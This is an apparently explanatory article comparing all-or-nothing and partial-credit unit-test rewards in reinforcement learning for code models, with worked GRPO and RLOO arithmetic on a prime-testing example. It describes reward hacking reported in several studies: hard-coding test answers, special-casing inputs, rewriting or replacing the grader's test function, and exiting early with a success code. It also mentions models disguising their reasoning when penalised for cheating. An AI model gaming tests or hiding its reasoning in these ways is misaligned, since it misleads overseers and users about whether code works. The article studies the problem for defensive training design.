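# Pass/fail and partial-credit rewards from unit tests: how each is gamed when models are trained to write code

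## How unit tests are turned into a reward

Reinforcement learning from unit tests trains language models to write code. The model attempts a programming task many times, grading software runs each attempt against a set of unit tests, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and those like the low-scoring ones less likely. A unit test, long a common tool in software development, runs a program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of models that learn to cheat on coding tasks, includes a test that checks whether the function `is_sublist` returns `False` for the lists `[2,4,3,5,7]` and `[3,7]`. If the function returns anything else, Python raises an error and the grader marks the code incorrect.

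Unit tests are an attractive source of reward because a computer can run them without a human reading the code. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for programming, treats execution as the most faithful reward for code generation where compiler or unit-test feedback is available. But a test suite is a finite list of inputs, and most tasks accept far more inputs than anyone could list, so the suite checks only a sample of the behaviour its designer wants. According to *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026), the reward is reliable only when the suite is complete and its expected outputs are trustworthy. No finite suite is strictly complete for a task that accepts any whole number.

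### From test results to a single number

Suppose a task $x$ comes with $K$ tests, and write $s_k(y)=1$ if program $y$ passes test $k$ and $s_k(y)=0$ if it fails. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, define the pass rate as the fraction of tests passed:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k(y)$$

The pass-rate reward is this fraction itself. The binary reward keeps only the question of whether the fraction equals 1:

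$$R_{\text{pass}}(x,y)=r(x,y),\qquad R_{\text{bin}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } r(x,y)=1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With ten tests, the pass-rate reward can take eleven values and the binary reward can take two. Both give the maximum reward of 1 only to programs that pass every test, so they differ only in how they score programs that fail at least one. Some openly published training recipes use the pass-rate reward, and others use the binary reward.

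The binary reward takes little code. A teaching version in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the candidate program and the tests into a temporary directory, runs the standard Python test runner there with a three-second limit, and returns 1 if the runner exits with a success code and 0 otherwise. The textbook warns that a production system also needs a hardened sandbox (a sealed environment where untrusted code can do no damage), resource limits and no network access. The grader has to do slightly more for a pass-rate reward, because it must record each test's result separately and continue after the first failure.

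The time limit matters more than it may seem to, because it decides whether a slow but correct program counts as right or wrong. Li and colleagues set it for each problem from the running time of a known correct solution, $t_{\text{canon}}$. They allow three times that long, but never less than 10 seconds or more than 30:

$$t_{\text{limit}}=\min\big(\max(3\,t_{\text{canon}},\,10\text{ s}),\,30\text{ s}\big)$$

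Where they have no known solution to time, they allow 10 seconds.

### From rewards to an update

Whether training should make a program more likely depends on how its reward compares with those of the model's other attempts at the task. A reward of 0.6 is good if the others mostly score 0.2 but poor if they mostly score 0.9. The algorithms most relevant here therefore sample several attempts at the same task and compare them. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and the rollouts for one task form a group. A rollout's advantage is how far its reward is above or below the group's average.

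In each training step of Li and colleagues' experiments, the current model receives 64 problems and writes 16 rollouts for each, 1,024 programs in all. The grader runs every program against its problem's tests and returns a reward. The algorithm converts the 16 rewards for each problem into 16 advantages, updates the model's parameters once, and discards the programs, since the next step needs new ones from the updated model. A full run has 768 steps and produces nearly 800,000 programs.

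The two algorithms that Li and colleagues compare, GRPO and RLOO, differ in how they compute the advantage. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where its developers used it to train a model on mathematics problems with 64 sampled answers per question. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. For a group of $N$ rollouts with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_N$, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

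$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma+\varepsilon},\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(R_j-\mu)^2}$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ only prevents division by zero and can be ignored in hand calculations. The $\sigma$ above is the population standard deviation, which divides by $N$. Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by $N-1$ and is about 12% larger in a group of five and 3% larger in a group of sixteen. This makes the advantages slightly smaller but doesn't change their sign or order.

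Under a binary reward the GRPO formula simplifies. If a share $p$ of the group passes every test, with $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, then $\mu=p$ and $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. As Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, derive, the advantage is then

$$A=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\ \text{ for a pass},\qquad A=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\ \text{ for a failure}$$

so a success on a task where most rollouts fail carries a large positive advantage, and a failure on a task where most succeed carries a large negative one.

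RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each rollout with the average of the others and does not divide by anything:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=R_i-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j=\frac{N}{N-1}\,(R_i-\mu)$$

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied this estimator, which came from earlier work by Kool and colleagues, to training language models. Subtracting the average makes the updates vary less from sample to sample. Because the average leaves out rollout $i$ itself, subtracting it adds no systematic error to the estimated direction of improvement.

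RLOO and GRPO both start from $R_i-\mu$, so they agree on which rollouts score above the group mean and which score below it. RLOO then multiplies by a constant close to 1, as the second form of its formula shows, while GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards. If the pass rates in a group differ by only a single test, the advantages are therefore small under RLOO, but under GRPO they are on the same scale as those from a group split between 0 and 1. This difference in scale matters a good deal when many of the rewards in a group are partial.

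With the advantages in hand, the algorithm moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes rollout $y_i$ when given task $x$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points towards the parameter changes that would raise it fastest. A positive advantage pushes that probability up, a negative one pushes it down, and a larger advantage pushes harder. (GRPO usually also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. Li and colleagues use each batch for a single update, so in their experiments the limit never takes effect.)

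Under these formulas, if all the rollouts in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task at that step, whether the programs all passed or all failed. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* calls outcome supervision, each rollout receives a single reward at its end, and every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout receives the same advantage. If a program fails because of one bad line, the update therefore makes its sound lines less likely too. The model can learn to tell the sound lines from the bad one only from many rollouts that share some lines and not others.

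An older family of algorithms trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward and uses that prediction as the point of comparison. GRPO saves memory by omitting the critic, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it often needs many more samples per prompt because a completion's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. The same program can therefore have a positive advantage in a weak group and a negative one in a strong group.

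### Reward hacking and special-casing

The update makes the model more likely to write programs that score well on the tests, and a program can score well without doing what the tests were written to check. Getting a high reward in a way the designer did not intend is called reward hacking. Anthropic (2025), in its system card (a published safety report) for the models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, gives two examples, hard-coding, where a solution directly outputs the expected values, and special-casing, where a solution is not general enough. The two overlap in practice, so "special-casing" here covers both and means code that gives the right output for particular tests without solving the problem. It is often a chain of "if" statements that check for the exact inputs the tests use, which is the pattern that *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, looks for.

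Some hacks attack the grader instead. *Shallow Beliefs* describes a program that ends its own process with a success code before any assertion runs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) includes a prompt for an automated judge that also lists programs that read the test file to decide what to return and programs that modify or disable the tests. A well-built sandbox can prevent most of these hacks. Special-casing is harder to prevent because it is ordinary code that takes an input and returns an output, as any solution must.

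Failing is different from hacking. The same judge prompt defines a hack as code meant to pass the tests without correctly solving the general problem, and it explicitly excludes ordinary attempts that turn out wrong or unfinished. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which measures hacking in trained models, likewise defines hacking as any way of passing the tests without solving the task. Judges that apply these definitions read the code, whereas a reward computed from test results depends only on those results.

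Training can reinforce cheating even if the model doesn't intend to cheat. If one rollout in sixteen happens to special-case the test inputs and scores above its group's average, the update makes that rollout more likely, using the same formula it applies to good solutions.

### An example: testing for primes

The two rewards are easy to compare on a small task in which a program reads a whole number of up to nineteen digits and prints "Yes" if it is prime and "No" otherwise. The grader checks that the printed text exactly matches the expected answer.

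There are ten tests. Five use small numbers, of which three are composite (such as 91, which is 7 × 13) and two are prime. The other five use numbers near $10^{18}$, of which three are composite and two are prime. The designer included the large numbers to catch slow programs, and chose large composites that are each the product of two primes near $10^9$ so that a simple search would not find a small divisor. The correct answer is "No" for the six composites and "Yes" for the four primes.

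Five programs attempt the task:

- The correct program uses a fast method such as the Miller–Rabin test, which settles whether a number of this size is prime through a handful of calculations with remainders, without searching for a divisor. It passes all ten tests almost instantly.
- The slow honest program tries every possible divisor up to the square root. The method is right, and on small numbers it finishes at once. On a number near $10^{18}$ it has to try about a billion divisors, which takes something like a minute in plain Python. The known correct solution runs in far less than a second, so the rule that Li and colleagues use would set the limit at 10 seconds, and the program times out on all five large numbers. It passes 5.
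- The near-miss uses the same fast method as the correct program but prints "NO" where the task asks for "No". It fails on every composite number and passes on the four primes.
- The constant program ignores its input and always prints "No". It passes on all six composites.
- The full-pass exploit contains a table of the ten test inputs with their answers. It looks up the input, prints the stored answer, and passes all 10.

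The exploit requires the ten inputs. In *Shallow Beliefs*, the prompt contains the unit tests, so the model can copy them into its program. If the tests are hidden, meaning that the grader uses them but the model is not shown them, the model would need another source, such as a public copy of the tests in its training data.

All of these programs are plausible. Li and colleagues had a language model sort the failed programs from a real training run into categories they supplied, which included near-miss bugs, solutions too slow for the time limit, and heuristics or special-casing that could pass many tests without being correct for all inputs.

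| Program | Small composites (3) | Small primes (2) | Large composites (3) | Large primes (2) | Tests passed | Binary reward | Pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Slow honest | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Near-miss | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Constant "No" | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Full-pass exploit | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1.0 |

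Both rewards are the same for the correct program and the exploit. Any other formula based only on these ten results would also give the two programs equal rewards, because their rows are identical. To tell them apart, the grader would need an eleventh number that is missing from the stored table, or some way of examining the code itself.

The binary reward gives all three failures the same score. The pass-rate reward ranks them in nearly the opposite order from the one a programmer would choose. The near-miss, which needs only one letter changed from upper to lower case, scores lowest. The slow program, which needs a faster method, comes next. The constant program, which contains no attempt at the problem, scores highest, at 0.6. The ranking also depends on which numbers the designer chose for the tests. If the suite had contained six primes and four composites, still with five small numbers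 and five large ones, the same near-miss would have scored 0.6 and the same constant program 0.4.

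## What an all-or-nothing reward pays for

Under the binary reward, the near-miss from the prime-testing example scores 0, the same as an empty file. A correct algorithm, a table of stored answers and a program that disables the grader all score 1, so training reinforces whichever kind of full pass the model produces. On easy tasks, most full passes are correct code. On a task that the model almost never solves, an exploit can be the only rollout in the group that scores 1, so the update reinforces only the exploit.

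Consider a group made up of the slow program, the near-miss, the constant program and the full-pass exploit. Their rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. With one pass in four, the GRPO formula that Wang and colleagues derive for binary rewards gives

$$A_{\text{exploit}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.75}{0.25}}\approx +1.73,\qquad A_{\text{others}}=-\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{0.75}}\approx -0.58$$

The update makes the exploit more likely and discourages the other three equally, including both the near-miss and the constant program. RLOO follows the same pattern on a smaller scale, giving +1 to the exploit and −0.33 to each of the others.

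If the correct program joins the group, two rollouts in five pass. The correct program and the exploit then get the same advantage, +1.22, and the three failures get −0.82 each. The exploit's advantage is smaller than it would be if only the exploit passed.

More generally, suppose that a share $h$ of the model's rollouts on a task are honest full passes and a share $e$ are exploits. In a large group all of them get the same positive advantage, so exploits receive a fraction

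$$\frac{e}{h+e}$$

of the total upward push. If one rollout in a thousand is an exploit and one in five is an honest pass, exploits receive about 0.5% of the push. If honest passes are as rare as exploits, they receive half of it, and if the model never solves the task they receive all of it. The model's initial tendency to cheat can be identical in all three cases.

GRPO also gives a single passing rollout a larger advantage when the group is larger. If one of 16 rollouts passes, it gets an advantage of +3.87, while each of the 15 failures gets −0.26. This is useful when the pass is the model's first correct solution to a hard problem, but a pass that exploits the tests gets the same advantage.

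An exploit may also have the advantage of working on more than one task. A new task usually needs a different algorithm, but code that disables the grader can work on every task that uses the same grader. A model that learns the exploit on a few hard problems can then use it on problems it would otherwise have solved honestly.

### Groups that teach nothing

Most groups on a hard task contain neither an honest pass nor an exploit. Every rollout earns 0, every advantage is 0, and the group is silent. How often this happens depends on the chance $q$ that a single rollout passes every test, by whatever route, and on the group size $G$. If the rollouts are independent, all of them pass with probability $q^G$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-q)^G$, so

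$$P(\text{silent})=q^G+(1-q)^G$$

With eight rollouts and $q=0.1$, the first term is negligible and the second is $0.9^8\approx 0.43$, so the model learns nothing from about 43% of such groups. At $q=0.05$, it learns nothing from about 66%.

| Chance that one rollout passes every test | Silent groups of 8 | Silent groups of 16 | Silent groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
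| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a task that the model passes 90% of the time produces silent groups as often as one it passes 10% of the time. If the tasks differ in difficulty, applying the formula to a dataset's average pass rate underestimates the share of silent groups. For example, if the model never solves half the tasks and passes the other half 20% of the time, the average pass rate is 10%, but 58% of groups of eight are silent, compared with 43% in the table.

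Silent groups waste computing time, since the model has to write the programs and the grader has to run them before anyone knows that they all scored alike. They also waste information. In a group with one near-miss and seven empty files, the near-miss is clearly better, but the binary reward gives all eight the same score. Larger groups are silent less often but take proportionally more computing time, and at $q=0.01$, more than half of the groups are still silent even with 64 rollouts each.

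Groups that aren't silent also differ in how much they contribute. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, give a formula for the total size of a group's GRPO advantages under a binary reward, which they credit to Dai and colleagues. With a share $p$ of the group passing,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}|A_i|=2G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The total peaks when half the rollouts pass. In a group of eight, four passes give a total of 8 and a single pass gives 5.3, about two-thirds of the maximum. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its total is proportional to $p(1-p)$ and drops faster, to 44% of the maximum for a single pass in eight. With a binary reward, most of the training signal therefore comes from tasks of medium difficulty.

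Designers respond by filtering tasks or groups by difficulty. Liu and colleagues note that DAPO, an open-source reinforcement learning system, discards groups whose rollouts all score alike. A designer can also have the model attempt each task several times before training and drop the tasks it always or never solves. Both methods leave more useful groups in the updates, but the model gets no practice on the hardest problems until it sometimes solves them.

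The two filters affect hacking differently. Suppose a model never solves a task honestly but writes an exploit once in a thousand rollouts. About 1.6% of its groups of 16 will contain an exploit. A filter that runs during training and discards groups whose rollouts all get the same reward will keep only those, so every group from this task that reaches the update will reinforce cheating. With a filter applied before training, the model would most likely have failed all of a handful of trial attempts, and the task would have been removed.

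### Full-pass exploits in training

Several research teams have trained models in environments where the models could use an exploit to pass every test, and the results broadly fit this argument. Three of the studies below used nearly the same reward: 3 points for passing every test, none for passing only some, and 0.5 for code that compiles. If every program in a group compiles, the 0.5 cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the advantages are the same as with a plain binary reward.

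Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems. They had already removed problems that the model solved in all 16 trial attempts. Before training, it solved about 20% of the remaining problems. The environment let the model's program replace the function that the grader called to run the tests. The researchers had deliberately introduced this flaw in an earlier version of the test bed in December 2025. The prompt named the function but did not say that the program could replace it, and the researchers did nothing else to encourage cheating.

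Wong and colleagues ran the training ten times with the problems in different orders, and exploits came to outnumber correct solutions in every run. They then repeated the experiment with an easier set of 992 problems, of which the model initially solved 49%. Only six of ten runs ended in hacking, and hacking took over about 70 steps later on average. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some of the hacking rather than just delayed it.

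Leaving out the compilation points, an honest attempt on the hard set earned an average of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points at the start of training, while a working exploit earned 3. On the easy set, an honest attempt earned about 1.5 points on average. A working exploit still earned more, but more of the honest attempts in its group also passed, so its reward stood out less.

Another of their experiments shows that a full-pass reward can reinforce unneeded behaviour along with the solution. The researchers removed every successful hack from training, using their own record of which rollouts were hacks. Hacking still took over in four of the ten runs. Some of the remaining rollouts solved the problem correctly but also replaced the test function unnecessarily. Their correct solutions earned full reward, and because GRPO gives the same advantage to every token in a rollout, the update reinforced the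 replacement function as well as the solution.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested the role of scarce honest reward more directly. They trained two other small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The models had permission to rewrite the test function, although no prompt told them to. Across five runs of each model, training went through the same three phases:

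- For roughly the first 10 steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests, but most of them gained nothing because the new tests contained checks that the model's own program failed.
- From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems and seldom succeeded.
- After that they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with versions that could not fail, and hacking came to dominate.

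On test problems where they could rewrite the tests, the trained Phi model hacked 99.9% of the time and the Llama model 78.9%. When it could not rewrite them, Phi solved 1.2% of the LeetCode problems, compared with 15.2% for a Phi model trained in an environment where it could not change the tests. For Llama, the figures were 1.9% and 6.8%. Wu and Tang also trained two Qwen3 models in the flawed environment, and these ended with hack rates of 79.0% and 75.2%.

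To find out why the models returned to hacking, the researchers first switched to easy and medium problems. Phi then kept solving problems honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still went back to hacking. The researchers next capped how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10 of the 256 rollouts in a step. The lower the cap, the sooner both models turned to hacking. The cap experiment is more convincing because it changes how much honest success the model learns from without changing the problems. Changing the difficulty could affect hacking in other ways, for instance by changing what kind of programs the model writes.

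In a third study, *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict before a training run when hacking would take over. They collected 325 runs with two sizes of Qwen3 model and recorded the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach this point sooner. One would expect this if the outcome depends on the ratio of exploits to honest passes, though they did not test this ratio directly.

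Runs with larger groups, up to 64 rollouts per problem, could also reach the halfway point earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because more attempts give the model more chances to discover a rare exploit. In the one-in-a-thousand example above, increasing the group from 16 rollouts to 64 raises the share of groups with an exploit from 1.6% to 6.2%. Sampling more programs is the obvious remedy for silent groups, but it also makes exploits easier to find.

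Presenting easy problems first made hacking take over earlier than many other orderings did. Deng and colleagues suggest this may be because hard problems then bunch together late in training, when few correct rollouts are available to compete with an exploit. The result is compatible with Wong and colleagues' finding that easier problems reduce hacking, because Wong and colleagues replaced hard problems, whereas an easy-first ordering only postpones them. Four orderings that Deng and colleagues designed and chose with their simulator's help delayed the takeover by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard orderings.

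Most of these runs used the same kind of flaw as the other two studies, but 20 used one closer to ordinary special-casing. The prompt showed a few example tests, and a program that passed only those examples earned full reward. Early on, most programs that exploited this flaw were wrong solutions that happened to get the examples right. Programs that hard-coded the example answers were much rarer, but they eventually dominated, probably because the model can reuse hard-coding on any problem with visible examples, whereas a wrong solution that happens to pass is specific to one problem. This would also fit the researchers' finding that rewarding hacks on some problems raised the hacking rate on others.

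AI companies have also studied reward hacking in their own models, and Wong and colleagues cite two of these studies. In a 2025 OpenAI study, Baker and colleagues found that penalising a model for cheating that shows in its written reasoning can fail to stop the cheating and can lead the model to disguise its reasoning. In a November 2025 Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learn to hack can become misaligned in other ways. Both findings are about what happens once a model hacks, so they give a reason to take full-pass exploits seriously but don't help much in choosing between a binary and a pass-rate reward.

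### Whether the binary reward is to blame

Experiments by Wu and Tang and by Deng and colleagues show that models trained on a pass-all reward can learn to hack. Wu and Tang's also show that models learn to hack faster when they rarely succeed honestly. Neither group made a partial-credit run for comparison, so the experiments can't show that a pass-rate reward would have prevented the hacking.

Wong and colleagues tried partial credit in their LeetCode environment by replacing the 3 points for a full pass with 3 points multiplied by the fraction of tests passed. By the end of training, the amount of hacking was almost the same under both rewards. There was a reasonable argument that partial credit would help. If honest passes are scarce because the binary reward ignores everything short of a full pass, then rewarding partly correct solutions should help honest attempts compete with exploits.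 But the first exploits appeared at about the same time under both rewards. They took slightly longer to become dominant with partial credit, though the delay was not statistically significant.

Partial credit raised the average reward in each group, so the first 50 exploits in a run had a smaller average advantage than under the binary reward, which may explain the slight delay. But an exploit that passes every test earns the maximum under either reward, so the update still favours it over any honest program that fails a test. The comparison covers one small model and one kind of flaw, and a modest effect in either direction could easily have gone undetected. Still, it gives little reason to expect that switching to partial credit will fix an environment where the model can replace the tests.

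### The case for the binary reward

The binary reward does protect against programs that pass some of the tests without solving the problem. The constant program in the prime example passes six of the ten tests and gets no reward. A lookup table with nine of the ten answers right also gets no reward. A program that guessed "Yes" or "No" at random would pass half the tests on average, but all ten only about once in a thousand attempts. The model gets a reward for special-casing only if it covers every test, which is difficult when the tests are numerous and hidden.

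The pass-rate reward offers no such protection, and *X-Coder* describes a model trained on the fraction of tests passed that did pick up some special-casing. In *X-Coder* (2026), the researchers inspected 700 of the trained model's programs by hand and found a hacking pattern in 60 of them, or 8.6%. Of these, 56 hard-coded sample inputs and outputs. All but one of the 60 failed the hidden tests, so a binary reward based on those tests would have paid nothing for them. (The researchers report no matching run with a binary reward, so the 8.6% may have little to do with partial credit.)

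The binary reward also has a simple relationship to the designer's goal. Its average over many rollouts equals the probability that the model passes every test:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{bin}}]=P(\text{every test passes})$$

If the tests accept all correct programs and no others, the average all-or-nothing reward is the probability that the model solves the task, and the model can raise it only by solving tasks more often. Suppose one way of writing programs solves the problem 40% of the time and otherwise passes no tests, while another never solves it but always passes 60% of the tests. The all-or-nothing reward averages 0.4 for the first and 0 for the second, which is the order a user would want. The pass-rate reward averages 0.4 for the first and 0.6 for the second, which reverses that order.

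This argument depends on the quality of the tests. Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that real test suites accept some wrong programs, and that these programs earn full reward every time they appear.

Tests can also reject correct programs, and the binary reward is especially fragile here because one wrong expected output turns a 1 into a 0. *X-Coder* gives an error rate of 5.27% per test for its own expected outputs. If such errors were independent, about 42% of ten-test suites would contain at least one (the share would be lower if errors cluster in particular tasks). When a suite contains a wrong expected output, a correct program that leaves the tests alone earns 0, while a program that replaces the tests still earns 1.

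## What partial credit pays for

The pass-rate reward pays for every test a program passes, whatever the reason it passes. Take a group of four from the prime-testing example: the slow honest program, the near-miss, and two copies of the constant program that always prints "No". Their rewards are 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. The mean is 0.525 and the standard deviation is about 0.083, so GRPO gives

$$A_{\text{slow}}\approx -0.30,\qquad A_{\text{near-miss}}\approx -1.51,\qquad A_{\text{constant}}\approx +0.90$$

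with +0.90 going to each copy of the constant program. The update makes both honest programs less likely, and it pushes hardest against the near-miss, the one closest to being correct. RLOO gives the same signs on a smaller scale (−0.03, −0.17 and +0.10). Under the binary reward all four programs would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group, which in this case is the better outcome.

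Adding a correct program to these four helps somewhat. The correct program gets +1.86, and the constant programs drop to −0.10 each. But the slow program gets −0.59 and the near-miss −1.08, so the update still discourages these two genuine attempts far more than the constant programs.

How often does an honest approach have to succeed before it beats the constant program? Suppose it solves the problem with probability $s$ and passes a fraction $f$ of the tests when it fails, while the constant program always scores $c$. The honest approach has the higher average reward only if

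$$s+(1-s)f>c,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s>\frac{c-f}{1-f}$$

With $c=0.6$ and $f=0.45$, the average score of the slow program and the near-miss, the honest approach must solve the problem at least 27% of the time. Under the binary reward, any success rate above zero is enough.

Under GRPO, an honest attempt can need an even higher success rate for its average advantage to be positive. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts are copies of the constant program and one is an honest attempt. The honest attempt gets +3.87 if it passes every test and −3.87 if it scores anything below 0.6, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between its score and the others. It therefore has to succeed more than half the time. Under RLOO the required success rate stays at 27%. Under the binary reward, a lone honest attempt gets +3.87 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so any chance of passing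 makes its average advantage positive.

### What makes tests easy to special-case

A constant program's pass rate is the share of tests whose expected output matches its answer. On a yes/no task, the more common answer is correct for at least half the tests, so a constant program that gives that answer scores at least 0.5. On a task whose answer is a long list or a large number, a constant program usually scores close to zero.

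This gets worse when most tests have the same correct answer, which a designer can cause by accident. Only about one whole number in 41 near $10^{18}$ is prime. If the designer draws test inputs at random from that range, a program that always prints "No" passes about 98% of the tests on average. About 78% of ten-test suites drawn this way contain no prime at all, so on those suites the program earns full marks under the binary reward too.

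Public examples are another easy source of credit. If the prompt shows two of the ten tests, a program that hard-codes those two answers with "if" statements earns 0.2 under the pass-rate reward and 0 under the binary reward. MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, puts all three tests for each problem in the prompt. *CodeRL* (2022) and *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), two early projects that trained code models with reinforcement learning, both warn that this occasionally leads models to hard-code the tests in an "if" expression, though neither reports how often. When every test is public, the pass-rate reward gives credit even to a program that hard-codes only some of the answers.

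Many similar small inputs have much the same effect, even when the model can't see any tests. Suppose the five small numbers in the prime example are all below 100. A program that hardcodes the 25 primes below 100 and prints "No" for everything else passes all five small tests and the three large composites. It scores 0.8, more than any of the failures in the original example.

The slow but correct program can also reach 0.8, up from 0.5, if the model adds a line that prints "No" for any input above a million, but it is then wrong on every prime in that range. The proper fix is a faster method such as Miller–Rabin, which would raise the reward to 1.0. However, that is much harder to write, and a buggy first version could easily score below 0.5. Under the pass-rate reward, the model can therefore gain a quick 0.3 by giving up on large inputs, which would gain it nothing under the binary reward.

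All of this follows from counting each test equally. Twenty tests of one easy case carry twenty times the weight of a single test of the case that matters. (Grouping the tests, so that a program must pass a whole set to earn anything for it, is one way to reduce this.)

With a better-designed suite, partial credit can reward real progress. In a group with one near-miss and seven empty files, GRPO gives the near-miss an advantage of +2.65 under a pass-rate reward, whereas a binary reward would give all eight programs an advantage of zero. If the task asked for the number's smallest prime factor instead of a yes or no, a constant program would pass few tests, and programs with a sound method would usually score highest. How often the pass rate ranks real programs in the wrong order has to be measured and can't be calculated from these examples.

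### Credit for compiling, running and printing

A pass-rate reward still gives 0 to every program that fails every test, and a weak model may write little else. Staged rewards go further down and give credit for steps short of correctness, such as compiling or running without an error. The idea is older than GRPO. The researchers behind *CodeRL* used a fixed ladder with four rungs:

$$r=\begin{cases}-1.0&\text{the program does not compile}\\-0.6&\text{it stops with a runtime error}\\-0.3&\text{it runs but fails at least one test}\\+1.0&\text{it passes every test}\end{cases}$$

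On this ladder, a program that fails one test gets the same −0.3 as a program that fails all of them, so the constant program gains nothing from its six passes. It does gain from running without a crash. *CodeRL* subtracts a baseline program's reward from each program's reward. The model writes the baseline by picking the most likely token at each step. If the baseline crashes and the constant program doesn't, the constant program's reward is 0.3 higher than the baseline's, and the update reinforces it.

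On APPS, a benchmark of 10,000 programming problems, subtracting the baseline raised the share of test problems solved with one attempt each from 1.36% to 2.20%. The researchers think the version without a baseline did worse because it heavily penalises every incorrect program, including those that improve on what the model would otherwise write.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues kept most of this ladder and added a second reward that rises with the fraction of tests passed:

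$$r=-0.3+1.3\times\frac{N_{\text{pass}}}{N_{\text{pass}}+N_{\text{fail}}}$$

The reward runs from −0.3 for no passes to +1.0 for a full pass. The near-miss in the prime example would earn 0.22, the slow program 0.35 and the constant program 0.48, the same order as their pass rates but on a different scale. If this formula were the only reward, GRPO would produce exactly the same advantages as it does for the plain pass rate, because its normalization cancels the added constant and the multiplier.

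Instead of using GRPO, RLTF subtracts from each program's reward the reward of the best program the model has so far written for the same problem. Once a constant program's 0.48 is the baseline, another copy gains nothing, so training can't keep reinforcing it as it can in a GRPO group. The slow program and the near-miss still get negative scores, −0.13 and −0.26.

Adding the pass-fraction term to the other rewards brought a small measured benefit. The share of APPS problems solved in one attempt rose from 1.41% to 1.45%, about two more problems in a test set of 5,000. With a thousand attempts per problem, the share rose from 19.32% to 19.92%. Liu, Zhu and colleagues don't report the variation across repeated runs, so the first gain in particular could be noise.

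They also compared a second model's programs before and after training with the full set of rewards. After training, fewer programs stopped with an error, more passed every test, and more ran but gave wrong answers. The researchers attribute the last increase to programs that would have crashed before and now run far enough to give a wrong answer. That is plausible, but the published counts can't rule out that the model learned to write programs that avoid errors without really attempting the problem, which would produce the same increase.

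Both projects also had some protection that a modern GRPO run may lack. They mixed reinforcement learning with training on correct human solutions, which pulls the model back towards real attempts at the problem. *CodeRL* also trained its model offline, on programs collected beforehand, so an exploit the model discovered could not appear more often in later batches and be reinforced again.

A more recent design, described in *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026), gives much more credit for the lower steps. The models in that paper seldom passed all the tests. The best of the three open models wrote valid Python 83% of the time and fully correct programs 14% of the time. About a quarter of the failed programs printed nothing, often because they computed a value but never printed it. A reward based on tests gives such a program 0, although it may need only one more line.

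Their functional reward therefore gives 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing anything. A program that passes $k$ of $T$ tests gets

$$R_{\text{func}}=0.6+0.4\times\frac{k}{T}$$

The constant program passes six of ten tests and scores 0.84. The step from 0.4 to 0.6 was meant for the program with the missing print statement, but printing any text is enough to get it. A one-line program that prints "0" and passes no tests therefore scores 0.6, while a real attempt at the problem that crashes on a difficult input could score less.

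| Program | Pass-rate reward | Fixed ladder (2022) | Pass-fraction formula (2023) | Staged reward (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | +1.0 | +1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slow honest | 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.35 | 0.80 |
| Near-miss | 0.4 | −0.3 | +0.22 | 0.76 |
| Constant "No" | 0.6 | −0.3 | +0.48 | 0.84 |
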